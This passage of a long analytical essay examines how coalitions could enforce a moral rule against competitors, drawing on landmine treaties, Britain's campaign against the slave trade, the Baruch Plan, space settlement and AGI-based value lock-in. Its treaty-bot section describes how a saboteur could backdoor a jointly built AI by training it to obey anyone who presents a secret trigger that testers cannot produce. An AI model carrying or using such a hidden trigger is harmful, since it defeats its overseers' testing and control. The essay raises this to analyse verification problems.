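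Global Rift counts 162 remaining members of the Ottawa Convention in December 2026, but several former members are preparing to make anti-personnel mines. Finland plans to buy a million from domestic producers for about €100 million, according to Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026). Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Poland and Finland together plan to produce millions. The Baltic Times' *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025) reports that Lithuania's defence ministry said it would begin talks on buying or producing mines once it was free to do so. In December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that would let American forces use mines anywhere.

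Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020. The withdrawals can't explain that figure, because all five countries were still bound by the treaty for almost the whole year. Any effect on civilians would come later and depend on whether the new mines stay in storage.

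The withdrawals have also made the rule harder for Sweden to keep. Sweden stayed in the treaty, interprets it strictly, and is now Finland's ally in NATO. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland's mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026), Swedish forces can't plan or carry out operations that involve Finnish mines, and Swedish soldiers in a joint force could face legal risks. Each departure can therefore put the remaining members at a greater disadvantage and increase the pressure on them to leave.

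### Proposed treaties on artificial intelligence

Some researchers want to use arms control as a model for limiting artificial intelligence. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the computing power used to train AI systems and ban research that could lead to superintelligence. Inspectors would track specialised chips and check what they were being used for. Large data centres, like battleships, are hard to hide, but finding out what their chips are computing could expose commercial and military secrets, and a small research team is about as easy to conceal as a biological laboratory. Measures against violators would range from sanctions to disabling the dangerous project by force, even in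 a country that never joined. The institute acknowledged that governments did not yet have the political will to adopt the treaty.

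## Relying on one dominant enforcer

Weapons treaties have done little to stop violators when nobody was both able and willing to punish them. A dominant enforcer, a single power strong enough to impose the rule on every competitor within reach, could punish such violators. It might be a very strong member of the coalition or an institution the members set up together.

In the earlier example of 100 agents, a violation gains 4 units and the coalition detects half of all violations. Suppose one holder has the combined strength of 70 of those agents. Violators then lose 3 units a round on average, while the enforcer loses 0.75 for each agent's worth of its strength. The enforcer starts past both thresholds, so it skips the stage in which a small coalition falls behind by punishing. It can also act without waiting for partners to agree. Other holders may still free ride, but that no longer prevents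 enforcement.

However, nobody can punish the enforcer. If it breaks the rule, the other 30 agents can take back only 3 units on average for every 4 it gains, even if they all unite and it doesn't retaliate. They have to rely on its own moral constraint, or on limits it accepted before it became so strong.

### Hobbes's sovereign and Locke's lions

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people need a dominant power even if most of them want peace. He thought people were roughly equal in strength, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with help. So each person fears the others and has a reason to attack first. Promises don't solve this, because whoever keeps a promise first can't be sure the other side will keep it too. Hobbes's solution is for everyone to agree with everyone else to obey one man or assembly. Fear of this sovereign then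 makes it safe to keep promises.

Hobbes's sovereign makes no promise in return, so his subjects cannot accuse him of breaking one. Hobbes accepted this because a judge with power over the sovereign would be the real sovereign, and nobody could punish that judge. He also thought a monarch had little reason to ruin his subjects, since his own wealth and strength depended on theirs.

Locke objected that people who accept such a bargain protect themselves from polecats and foxes but think it safe to be devoured by lions. One agent with everyone's strength behind it may be more dangerous than many agents of roughly equal strength. Hobbes's reassurance about the monarch's interests is also weaker when the enforcer competes with those it polices. A king loses revenue if his merchants go bankrupt, but a trading nation may gain from the bankruptcy of a rival's merchants.

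Hobbes didn't propose a sovereign over states. He thought that kings, though always armed against one another, protected their subjects' work, so the lack of a common ruler caused less misery among states than among individuals. States are also much less equal in power than people, since a small state can't destroy a great power the way a weak person can kill a strong one who is asleep. One state might therefore become the enforcer without anyone's agreement.

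### How one protection agency could come to dominate

Nozick tried to show that a dominant enforcer could arise without a general agreement and without violating anyone's rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he starts from Locke's world without government, where people first defend one another and later pay agencies to protect them. Sometimes two agencies fight because they disagree about who is right in a quarrel between their clients. If one agency usually wins, the other's clients switch to it. If each wins near its own headquarters, people move or switch until each area has one agency. If the two are evenly matched, they tire of fighting and agree to accept a common court's decisions.

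Whichever happens, almost everyone in an area ends up under one system, because the value of protection, unlike that of most products, depends on how strong the competing agencies are. The second-best agency can't reliably protect anyone from the best agency's clients.

A few independents might still enforce their own rights. Nozick argues that the dominant association is permitted to stop them from punishing its clients by unreliable methods, but must compensate them for the disadvantage this causes. The cheapest way to do this is usually to protect them as well. The association then has a near monopoly of force and protects everyone in the area, which makes it a minimal state.

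The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard replied in 1977 that compensation is no substitute for consent. A convinced anarchist might consider no payment enough to make up for being ruled, yet the association would still force him to accept its decisions. Nozick also grants that independents have the same right as the association to resist methods they consider unreliable. The association's special position rests only on its greater power to use that right.

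His account also begins with clients who want protection and can pay for it. The people a moral coalition most wants to protect often can't hire anyone, so the enforcer has to work for them without payment.

### What counts as a singleton

A dominant enforcer with no serious rival would be a singleton. Bostrom's singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

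Many kinds of agency could have these powers, including a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. A singleton could contain many groups pursuing different aims, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom imagines a machine that guarantees only security and a few other background conditions, and that people hardly notice.

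Most dominant enforcers are much weaker than this. In the nineteenth century, Britain could search Brazilian ships, but it couldn't tax Brazil or redraw its borders.

Bostrom worries mainly that a singleton might turn out badly. A badly run state usually has neighbours that can overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants or give its people a better example, but a bad singleton has none. He also warns that trying to create a singleton by force is risky while opponents still have significant power. Assadi considers two ways a world government might form, voluntary union and world conquest. A coalition whose members refuse to start wars can use only voluntary union.

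### Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade

*Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) describes the fullest case of a moral rule imposed on competitors, Britain's campaign against the slave trade. Britain had a great deal to lose, because its ships carried 52 per cent of the enslaved people transported between 1791 and 1805, and its colonies that relied on slave labour produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar. In 1807 Parliament banned British subjects from the trade, closed British ports to foreign slave traders and stopped slave imports into the British West Indies.

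Britain's rivals carried on, and over the next 35 years sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. By 1850 Britain's share of world production was 15 per cent. Part of the fall probably came from Parliament's vote in 1833 to free the slaves in Britain's colonies, a further step that Britain took alone.

Most other slave-trading states agreed in principle to end the trade but did little to enforce their promises. International law protected foreign merchant ships from British searches, so Britain needed each state's consent. It sought treaties that let the warships of either country search ships flying the other's flag. Courts of Mixed Commission, with officials from both countries, would try the ships that the warships seized. Britain also wanted these courts to condemn ships plainly equipped to carry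 slaves, even if they had none on board. For years, slavers avoided these treaties by switching to a flag that still protected them, often the American one.

From about 1835, Britain relied more on force. Its patrol off West Africa grew from fewer than ten ships to about thirty by the late 1840s. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and three years later Portugal signed a treaty that satisfied Britain. Parliament passed a similar law against Brazil in 1845. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours, burned slave ships and slave depots, and sent men inland to pursue slavers, and by September Brazil had given in.

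Britain had the world's strongest navy, but it could act as a dominant enforcer only against countries too weak to resist. It agreed to suspend its search treaty with France in 1845 after searches had angered the French public. It backed down in 1841 and 1858 when the United States objected to British searches, and the Americans agreed to mutual searches only in 1862, during their civil war.

The Atlantic slave trade declined slowly. The main importing regions received 771,000 enslaved people in the 1790s. From 1811 to 1850, ships carried 2.1 million across the Atlantic, an average of 525,000 per decade, about a third fewer than in the 1790s. In the late 1840s, more than 78,000 people a year were still leaving West Africa as slaves, nearly as many as at the peak in the 1780s. Britain contributed to this when it ended its extra duties on foreign sugar in 1846, which increased demand for slaves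 in Brazil and Cuba.

The Atlantic slave trade ended when the importing countries closed their markets. France freed its colonial slaves in 1848, Brazil began to enforce its own ban in 1850, and Cuba banned further imports in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts, including the coercion of Brazil and Cuba, with eliminating about 80 per cent of the trade, and attribute the rest to independent French and American decisions. Naval patrols achieved much less on their own than they did once Britain also forced importing countries to enforce bans themselves.

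### What Britain lost and why it continued

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign reduced Britain's national income by an average of about 1.8 per cent a year for sixty years.

| Source of loss, 1808–67 | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Diplomacy, courts and naval patrols | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Lost income from slaving and from goods sold to slavers | 0.55% |
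| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost sugar shipping | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Total, as published | 1.78% |

The rows add up to 1.95 per cent, not 1.78. The difference equals the figure for exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the goods sold to slavers. The estimate also depends on what Britain would have earned from keeping the trade and what its ships and capital could earn elsewhere.

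Even so, a moral coalition should distinguish the cost of enforcing a rule from the cost of following it, as the table does. Enforcement took only 0.05 per cent of national income, less than 3 per cent of the total cost. Nearly all the rest was the competitive disadvantage of keeping the rule and freeing the slaves, which Britain would have borne even if it had never searched a foreign ship. About 5,000 British people also died enforcing the rule, mostly from disease.

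Kaufmann and Pape attribute Britain's persistence mainly to its domestic politics. The abolition movement's core supporters were Protestant Dissenters, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists. Many of them saw slavery as part of the same corrupt order that denied them equal rights at home, and feared that God would punish the whole nation for it. After the electoral reform of 1832 they made up only about 21 per cent of voters, but the two main parties were just 4 to 16 percentage points apart in elections from 1835 to 1857. In 1841 a government fell after proposing to end the extra duties on foreign sugar, which the abolitionists wanted to keep.

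Parliamentary votes also suggest that conviction mattered. Gwee and Tan studied votes on whether to end the patrols and found that ideology was the dominant factor in support for keeping them, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025).

The lack of help from other countries may have strengthened Britain's resolve. Kaufmann and Pape suggest that countries acting together tend to argue about who is paying too much, whereas a country acting alone can come to see persistence as a matter of national pride. If so, a single enforcer may be less sensitive to free riding than coalition members. But Kaufmann and Pape know of no other international moral effort in modern history that was as expensive, so a coalition can't count on another country doing what Britain did.

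### The charge that the campaign served British power

Kaufmann and Pape argue that Britain gained no noticeable wealth or power from its campaign against the slave trade, although French and American critics suspected that it wanted the right to search ships so that it could control the seas. Britain's new naval bases in West Africa were thousands of miles from its most valuable trade routes. Cutting off the supply of slaves to Brazil and Cuba would mainly have raised the price of sugar and other tropical goods, which most of British society didn't want. The quarrel with France also helped push Britain towards an alliance with Russia that it would have preferred to avoid.

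This answers the charge about motives well, but it doesn't settle what the campaign led to. Kaufmann and Pape concede that the African bases may have become useful in the 1880s, when European powers were dividing up the continent, though nobody could have foreseen this in 1807 or even 1860. *Unanticipated consequences of "humanitarian intervention"* (2010) judges the campaign largely successful eventually, but finds that correcting its errors had extremely far-reaching effects. Even countries that trust an enforcer's present government have to consider what a later one might do with its position.

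An enforcer may also bring its other values. The abolitionists respected Africans as children of God but knew little about African cultures, and they wanted to turn freed slaves into pious Christians and obedient workers. Kaufmann and Pape call this cultural imperialism. They warn that a future state willing to bear such a burden may pursue a moral cause that others don't welcome.

Criticism can influence even an enforcer that nobody can punish. Britain took fairly costly military action against the Barbary pirates of North Africa, who enslaved Christian Europeans. *Do ourselves credit and render a lasting service to mankind* argues that Britain did this to answer moral criticism and show that it applied its principles consistently. But such criticism only influences an enforcer that cares about its reputation.

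### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it proposed to hand control of them to an international enforcer. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), reproduced by Atomic Archive, is the speech in which the financier Bernard Baruch presented the proposal to a United Nations commission on 14 June. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would inspect and license the rest. Only the Authority would be allowed to do research on atomic explosives, so that it would know enough to recognise misuse. An article published by the IAEA later called the thinking behind such proposals "an embryo of world government".

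International ownership would have made verification easier. When states run their own uranium plants, inspectors have to work out what each plant is for. If only the Authority could lawfully run dangerous plants, inspectors could identify any other such plant as a violation as soon as they found it.

Baruch wanted the treaty to set penalties in advance and make them as quick and certain as possible. The United Nations Charter let any of the five great powers veto punishment, but he insisted that no veto should protect a violator in atomic matters. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that critics at the time thought the veto mattered little. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without a vote, and removing the veto would not make that war any less dangerous.

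The order of steps caused as much trouble as the veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system of control was working, but the Soviet Union would first have to accept a survey of its resources. The Americans could then learn about Soviet uranium and withdraw with their bombs intact. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, made a similar complaint, comparing the negotiations to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and had to show both before the United States decided whether to play.

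The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order five days after Baruch's speech. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. This would have disarmed the United States before it had any assurance that the Soviet Union wasn't building a bomb. According to a history published by OSTI, an office of the US energy department, American officials also wanted to keep the bomb because they feared the Soviet army in Europe and were rapidly demobilising their own forces.

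At the end of December 1946 the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council, so they never took effect. A Soviet scientific adviser expected any international authority to be American in practice, and inspections could have shown American bombers where to strike. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American nuclear monopoly.

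Fairer terms might not have been enough. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, notes that in August 1945 he started a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up, and said Stalin knew that Truman wouldn't give up American bombs either. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks faced so many obstacles that they would almost certainly have failed anyway.

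While the United States was the only nuclear power, several of its generals favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and the British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted it to threaten war. The United States didn't attack, partly because the public didn't want another major war and partly because the country had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, so the United States had only four years to act as the sole nuclear power.

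### Force against Iran's nuclear programme

The United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 to keep it from gaining the ability to build a nuclear weapon. Iran denies wanting one. Both attacking countries have nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the United States, but not Iran, to have them.

According to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. Iran hasn't let inspectors into the bombed sites since, or said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of which was close to weapons grade. The attack removed much of Iran's known capacity but left inspectors knowing less about what remained.

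After further fighting, the United States and Iran reached an interim agreement in June 2026. The draft required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them (AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026)). By August, Iran was saying that the agreement had never taken effect because the United States had violated it soon after making it (Reuters' *Iran denies extending ceasefire with US* (2026)).

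In November, the United States and Iran were quietly negotiating, according to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026), but Iran refused to send its enriched uranium abroad. On 7 December, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the country's leader had not authorised talks and that the IAEA had no inspectors in Iran. He also said that Iran's expertise would allow it to rebuild the damaged sites, according to *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026) from the state broadcaster Press TV.

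Bombing can stop a violator for a time, but Iran still has its engineers and perhaps its uranium. The enforcers may therefore have to attack repeatedly, with less information each time. The attacks could also deter some governments from starting a weapons programme but persuade others to finish one in secret, because nobody has bombed North Korea's nuclear sites since it acquired the bomb.

An enforcer's position is harder to defend when it exempts itself from the rule. Britain banned its own slave trade before it searched foreign ships for slaves, while the United States and Israel deny Iran nuclear weapons but keep their own. Supporters can reply that police carry guns that they take away from criminals, and that fewer nuclear powers may make the world safer whoever does the enforcing. This reply works only if the enforcer needs the forbidden thing to enforce the rule. An enforcer that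 exempted itself from a ban on slavery would have no such excuse for violating it, because nobody needs slaves to suppress slavery.

### Strength that others can trust

A dominant enforcer needs a large lead over even the strongest competitor it has to restrain. When Britain was suppressing the slave trade, it could coerce Brazil but not the United States, so slavers used American flags for decades. The enforcer also needs to keep its lead for as long as violators can wait. Britain's naval supremacy outlasted the slave trade, but the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, which was too short.

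The enforcer must also be willing to keep paying for enforcement. Britain did so under governments of both parties because both needed the abolitionists' votes. An enforcer whose commitment depends on one leader is less reliable, as the American pause in foreign bribery cases showed. Violators that expect the enforcer to lose interest can hide their violations or stop for a few years.

Finally, competitors need to believe that the enforcer won't exploit its position. Suppose a competitor gains *B* if the enforcer only upholds the rule, but loses *L* if the enforcer uses its power to dominate. If *h* is the probability of domination, accepting the enforcer is worthwhile only when (1 − *h*)*B* is greater than *hL*, which means *h* must be less than *B*/(*B* + *L*). If *B* is 10 and *L* is 90, the competitor must think the chance of domination is below 10 per cent. A state that expects domination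 to end its independence may consider *L* so large that almost any risk is too much.

Such trust becomes harder to earn as the enforcer's lead grows, because the enforcer can take more from others and they can do less to hold it to its promises. It helps if the enforcer follows the rule too, but that wasn't enough to convince Britain's French and American critics. Mixed courts did more to earn trust, because only a court that included officials from the other country could condemn a ship that British officers had captured.

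The American plan on which Baruch based his own offered another kind of reassurance by proposing to spread the international authority's reactors and other plants across several countries, so that no country would control them all if the authority collapsed. But spreading them out would also have weakened the authority's hold over its members. Baruch warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might be able to build a bomb within a year.

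## Enforcing a rule across space and over very long periods

A coalition may remove the competitive handicap for a century, but the handicap could return if enforcement later collapses. If enforcement had a 1 per cent chance of collapsing in each century, it would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 100,000. To maintain a rule for that long, a coalition would need far more reliable enforcement than any in history. If people settle other stars, enforcement would also have to work across distances that news takes decades or longer to travel. Even if such enforcement is possible, it may not be desirable, because the same methods could preserve a bad rule.

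### The fastest settlers

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled a race between interstellar settlers. A "seed", a craft able to start a colony, lands at an "oasis", a resource-rich place such as a star. The colony grows and then launches its own seeds. Hanson assumes that settlers differ in their values, that colonies act independently and that nothing travels faster than light. He also assumes that nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever lands first.

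If seeds fly a distance *x* at speed *v*, and each colony waits a time *s* before launching them, the settlers advance at an average speed of *x*/(*s* + *x*/*v*). Suppose one group flies 10 light-years at a tenth of the speed of light and waits 100 years at each oasis. A second group travels the same way, but its moral rule makes it wait 102 years. After a million years, the second group is about 495 light-years behind, or roughly 50 stops, and the first group has already taken the best oases along the way.

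The settlers in front have no slack for keeping such a rule. If their numbers were growing from one generation to the next, some could accept fewer surviving offspring in return for more speed, for example by launching earlier, and would pull ahead. This continues until the leaders only just replace themselves, with an average of one seed from each oasis surviving to found a colony. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), a seed may contain anything from one mind to the information for building trillions. If seeds do carry minds, settlers who refused to send minds to almost certain destruction would soon lose their place at the front.

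Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. In 2008 he expressed modest confidence in it, estimating at least a 5 per cent chance that a similar set of assumptions would apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years.

The selection also needs many generations to work. Settlers who crossed 100,000 light-years in steps of 10 would go through 10,000 generations, while those who launched directly at distant targets might need only a few. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that competitive pressures might then lead to different strategies.

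Patience could help some of the slower settlers. Assadi describes an idea he traces to Carl Shulman, in which groups compete as hard as anyone at first and pursue their own values once they are safe. This would suit an agent that wants to use galaxies for happy lives, because it can postpone creating them. An agent that refuses to enslave or kill can't wait in the same way, because its constraint also applies during the race.

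### Why punishment arrives too late

Suppose a colony 100 light-years away starts keeping slaves. The coalition learns of it 100 years later, and a force travelling at half the speed of light takes another 200 years to get there. If the colony's gain from slavery grows by 1 per cent a year, a penalty that would have cancelled the gain at the start cancels only about a twentieth of it by the time the force arrives. An article in Nautilus compares the problem to calling the police about a robbery and waiting three weeks for them to come.

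Settlers at the frontier are even harder to punish because they keep moving away. In Hanson's account, seeds seldom survive very long voyages, so pursuers would have to stop and rebuild at oases that the frontier settlers have already stripped. Long-range weapons don't solve this, since distant targets can dodge by moving unpredictably.

Hanson therefore argues that coordination matters most when competitive settlement first becomes possible. While the economy around Earth is still growing and innovating quickly, richer and more advanced forces can overtake anyone who leaves early and breaks the rule. Once growth slows and everybody has the same technology, a head start is much harder to overcome. So the coalition has to impose its rule before the settlers leave, or send it with them.

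A coalition could forbid settlers to leave. Hanson's blog post *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* predicts that a future world government will be tempted to do this, because independent colonies could undo whatever it had achieved on population growth, economic competition or changing values. But a single group that escapes and keeps expanding can undo the coalition's success in stopping all the others. A ban would also stop settlers who would have kept the rule, and the lives they might have led would be lost.

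The alternative is to let settlers go only if they will keep the rule and enforce it on their neighbours. Hanson accepts that shared values could control settlement if every colonist prevented deviations among neighbours, descendants and future selves. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) think that each expedition could carry stable values and agreed procedures for settling differences if two branches met again.

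Almost every expedition would have to keep the rule. If 10,000 expeditions each had an independent one in 10,000 chance of abandoning it, the chance that at least one did so would be 63 per cent. To bring that below 1 per cent, each expedition's chance would have to be about one in a million. Neighbours who keep the rule could contain some expeditions that abandon it, but perhaps not one at the frontier with only empty oases ahead.

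### If defence is easier than attack

Once space is settled, much depends on whether colonies can conquer one another. Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, drawing on an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, imagines a war between two civilisations that have nothing useful left to invent. Each controls a galaxy, and the galaxies are 2.5 million light-years apart.

Laser beams would arrive without warning, but the attacker would be aiming with information that was 5 million years old when they struck, so a defender could avoid most of the damage by moving its habitats along irregular paths. Projectiles could steer towards their targets, but even at 90 per cent of the speed of light they would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from their launch, and the defender would only need to nudge them off course. An invasion fleet would have to brake, which would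 make it visible for thousands of years. Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first probably keeps it.

This is speculation about weapons nobody has built, and it assumes that the defender is mature and well prepared. A civilisation confined to one planet on a predictable orbit would be an easy target. Hanson also assumes in his model that settled oases take few resources to defend.

A defence this strong would protect slaveholders in another galaxy as well as those who keep the rule. Hanson thinks that destroying a distant oasis might remain feasible even if capturing it isn't. A coalition could threaten to destroy one, but doing so would kill the slaves too. If attack is easier, the coalition can punish distant violators, but violators can also conquer rule-keepers who have fallen behind, so keeping the rule remains a handicap for as long as the two sides can reach each other.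 Finnveden and colleagues cite a prediction that in about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have put all but a few dozen nearby galaxies out of reach.

No coalition on Earth could restrain alien competitors in advance. Assadi credits Finnveden with the point that the problem of competition arises again whenever civilisations from different planets meet. If defence is strong, a constrained civilisation loses only the territory that the aliens reach first. This loss may be small if the civilisation expands 1 per cent more slowly, since it then settles about 3 per cent less volume in the same time. If attack is strong, the aliens might overrun it and end the rule everywhere.

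A coalition that had banned settlement would be far worse off, with the resources of perhaps one star against those of many galaxies. Hanson acknowledges this disadvantage but expects that people may disregard a meeting with aliens perhaps a billion years away. Finnveden and colleagues cite models in which the first sighting of another civilisation is probably billions of years off, even on assumptions favourable to aliens. For the next few million years, then, a coalition's main competitors would probably be descendants of its own species.

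### Keeping a rule unchanged for millions of years

Whether a rule lasts, on Earth or among settlers in space, depends on how well its keepers can preserve it. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make extreme stability feasible. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They say little about how likely people are to use AGI this way, and they think such stability could be good or bad.

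Finnveden and colleagues begin with how an institution could preserve its founders' views. No one can ask the people who wrote a holy book how it applies to a technology they never imagined, but an institution could ask a stored mind, either an emulation of a human brain or an AI system that had learned the founders' views in detail. Keeping several digital copies would protect that mind against damage. If each copy of a bit has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and a majority of eleven less than once in 2 billion. A meteor could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would keep copies far apart and replace any that failed. Finnveden and colleagues consider this part of the argument solid.

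Next, the institution needs AI systems that pursue the stored values. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, but the institution would face an easier version of the problem than most AI developers do. AI of roughly human ability would be enough, and its values would only have to be close enough to the original. The institution could also use slow, expensive testing methods, because it could ban any rival AI built without them. Finnveden and colleagues think this version can probably be solved with enough time and investment. They also think that if people deploy AGI widely before solving it, AI systems with other goals will probably end up in control.

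Even a perfectly stored mind may change its values as it learns, so the institution would also have to prevent drift. For an important decision, it could start a fresh copy of the original mind and tell it only what it needed to know. It could also give several copies the evidence in different orders and follow the majority. Voting removes random drift, but it fails if the same argument changes every copy's values. Less informed copies would therefore supervise the more informed ones and object if the latter broke a rule that the originals never wanted broken. If these safeguards still seemed inadequate, the institution could avoid the argument that changes the copies' values, or halt philosophy and technology altogether.

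Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate practically all the internal drift it wanted to. They are less certain of this and the previous step than of their other steps, because they can't identify and rule out every source of drift. They also warn that some of these methods would be seriously unethical to use on human minds, and might be unethical to use on AI systems too. A coalition that refuses to kill or enslave would have to decide whether resetting a mind breaks its constraint.

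The last step is to stop challengers. Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, and they are confident that it could keep that dominance. Loyal machines would do all the essential work, so strikes and mutinies could not bring the institution down. Copies of everything important would be spread across the Earth, so only a worldwide disaster could destroy it, and nuclear-powered machines could survive the years of darkness after an asteroid impact.

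The institution would also have to keep people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for space without permission. At the extreme, it could have a separate AI system watch each person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power comparable to that of a human brain, or $88,000 a year per person. Finnveden and colleagues expect this price to fall greatly and think much less surveillance would probably be enough. Their main doubt is about cyberattacks, which might do more damage in a centralised world. The population could still vote to change the rules if the institution's values allowed it.

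No state has lasted anywhere near a million years, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that the usual causes of instability could disappear.

| Past cause of instability | Why it might not recur |
|---|---|
| Foreign intervention: Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals on Earth |
| Leaders age and die, and their successors want something else | AI systems need not age or die |
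| New technology spreads new values, as printing helped to spread Protestantism | A dominant power could keep its lead until there was little left to invent |
| Soldiers or officials join a rebellion | Loyal AI systems would do their jobs |

The effect of ageing may be smaller than it seems. One analysis found that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

They are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, because it could stop all change. Over billions or trillions of years, it would have to leave Earth and might run into aliens or unforeseen physical events. Aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they regard a probability of at least 20 per cent as fairly robust.

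The argument's main weakness for a moral coalition is that it covers only how a power that already dominates everyone could keep a rule in place. The coalition first has to get rivals to accept such a power.

### Treaty bots

Rivals may reject terms that suit them all because none can be sure that the others will comply. Deposits were meant to solve this commitment problem in the earlier example of two countries that divide disputed resources 60 to 40.

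Assadi describes another possible solution, which he credits to Bostrom and Shulman. The two countries would jointly build "treaty bots", robots designed to enforce the agreement without taking orders from either side. If the stronger country later tried to seize the rest, the bots would resist. Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest that powers with different values could design AI systems around a compromise and arm them to enforce it. Settlers could take such machines with them, so punishment would not have to come from light-years away.

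The builders would have to decide how strong to make the bots. If the bots could defeat either country alone but not both together, neither country could break the agreement by itself, but the two could still change it if both agreed. Bots strong enough to defeat both would make the agreement, including any mistakes in it, more permanent.

Assadi mainly doubts whether adversaries could build such a machine together without one of them secretly sabotaging it, as entrants in the warhead-verification contest did with much simpler programs. Some writers expect AGI systems to solve this by showing one another their code. Assadi replies that if future systems resemble vastly larger versions of today's machine learning systems, their code may be as opaque to them as our brains are to us. They might redesign themselves to be easier to read, but he thinks it is too early to be confident that technology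 will favour transparency over deception.

Testing the bots might not reveal sabotage. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an AI system could behave badly only when it receives an input that it can easily recognise but testers can't produce, such as the factors of a very large number. A saboteur could do this by multiplying two secret prime numbers and training the bot to obey anyone who presents those primes. The other side could test the bot for years without finding them.

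Finnveden and colleagues would respond with constant supervision and tools for reading the system's internal computations. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for highly transparent AGI could eventually develop it. But that institution would be checking its own machines, while a country that helps build a treaty bot has to check for flaws that a capable rival may have hidden on purpose. The country and its rival could instead use simpler machines that both understood completely. Such a machine might guard a border or release a deposit, but it probably couldn't tell whether the workers in an unfamiliar society were free to leave.

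## Whether universal enforcement becomes value lock-in

A coalition that could stop every competitor from keeping slaves for a million years could probably also stop them from changing any of its other rules. If one of those rules turned out to be wrong, perhaps nobody could correct it.

### Two definitions of lock-in

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues say that a feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a particular time if it could have turned out in many ways before then, but far fewer outcomes are likely from then on. Human extinction would be one example. They judge what is likely from the viewpoint of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours, so that a feature doesn't count as open just because we can't predict it.

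Global value lock-in applies the same idea to the values of powerful actors. Before lock-in, these actors might have adopted many different values, but afterwards they are very unlikely to adopt any outside a much smaller set. Lock-in need not be permanent, since Finnveden and colleagues also use the term for a state that lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the future is.

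The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), describes lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues object that whether change is impossible depends on whose options count. Suppose machines enforce a rule and could repeal it at any time, but their designers made sure they would never want to. Whether change is impossible is then unclear, but it is certainly very unlikely, so Finnveden and colleagues' own definition counts the rule as locked in.

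They admit that their definition also has a weakness. It treats a dictator's rash decision the same as the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries and would still listen to a new argument. A coalition therefore needs to know both how likely its rule is to change and whether a good argument could change it.

Enforcing a ban isn't enough for global value lock-in, because a ban restricts what agents do and can leave their values unchanged. A ruler who gives up slavery only for fear of the penalty still wants slaves. Incapacitation comes closer to lock-in if the coalition prevents agents with certain values from arising or gaining power. Even then, excluding one value system out of a hundred would barely narrow the range. But a coalition able to exclude one could go on to exclude most of the others.

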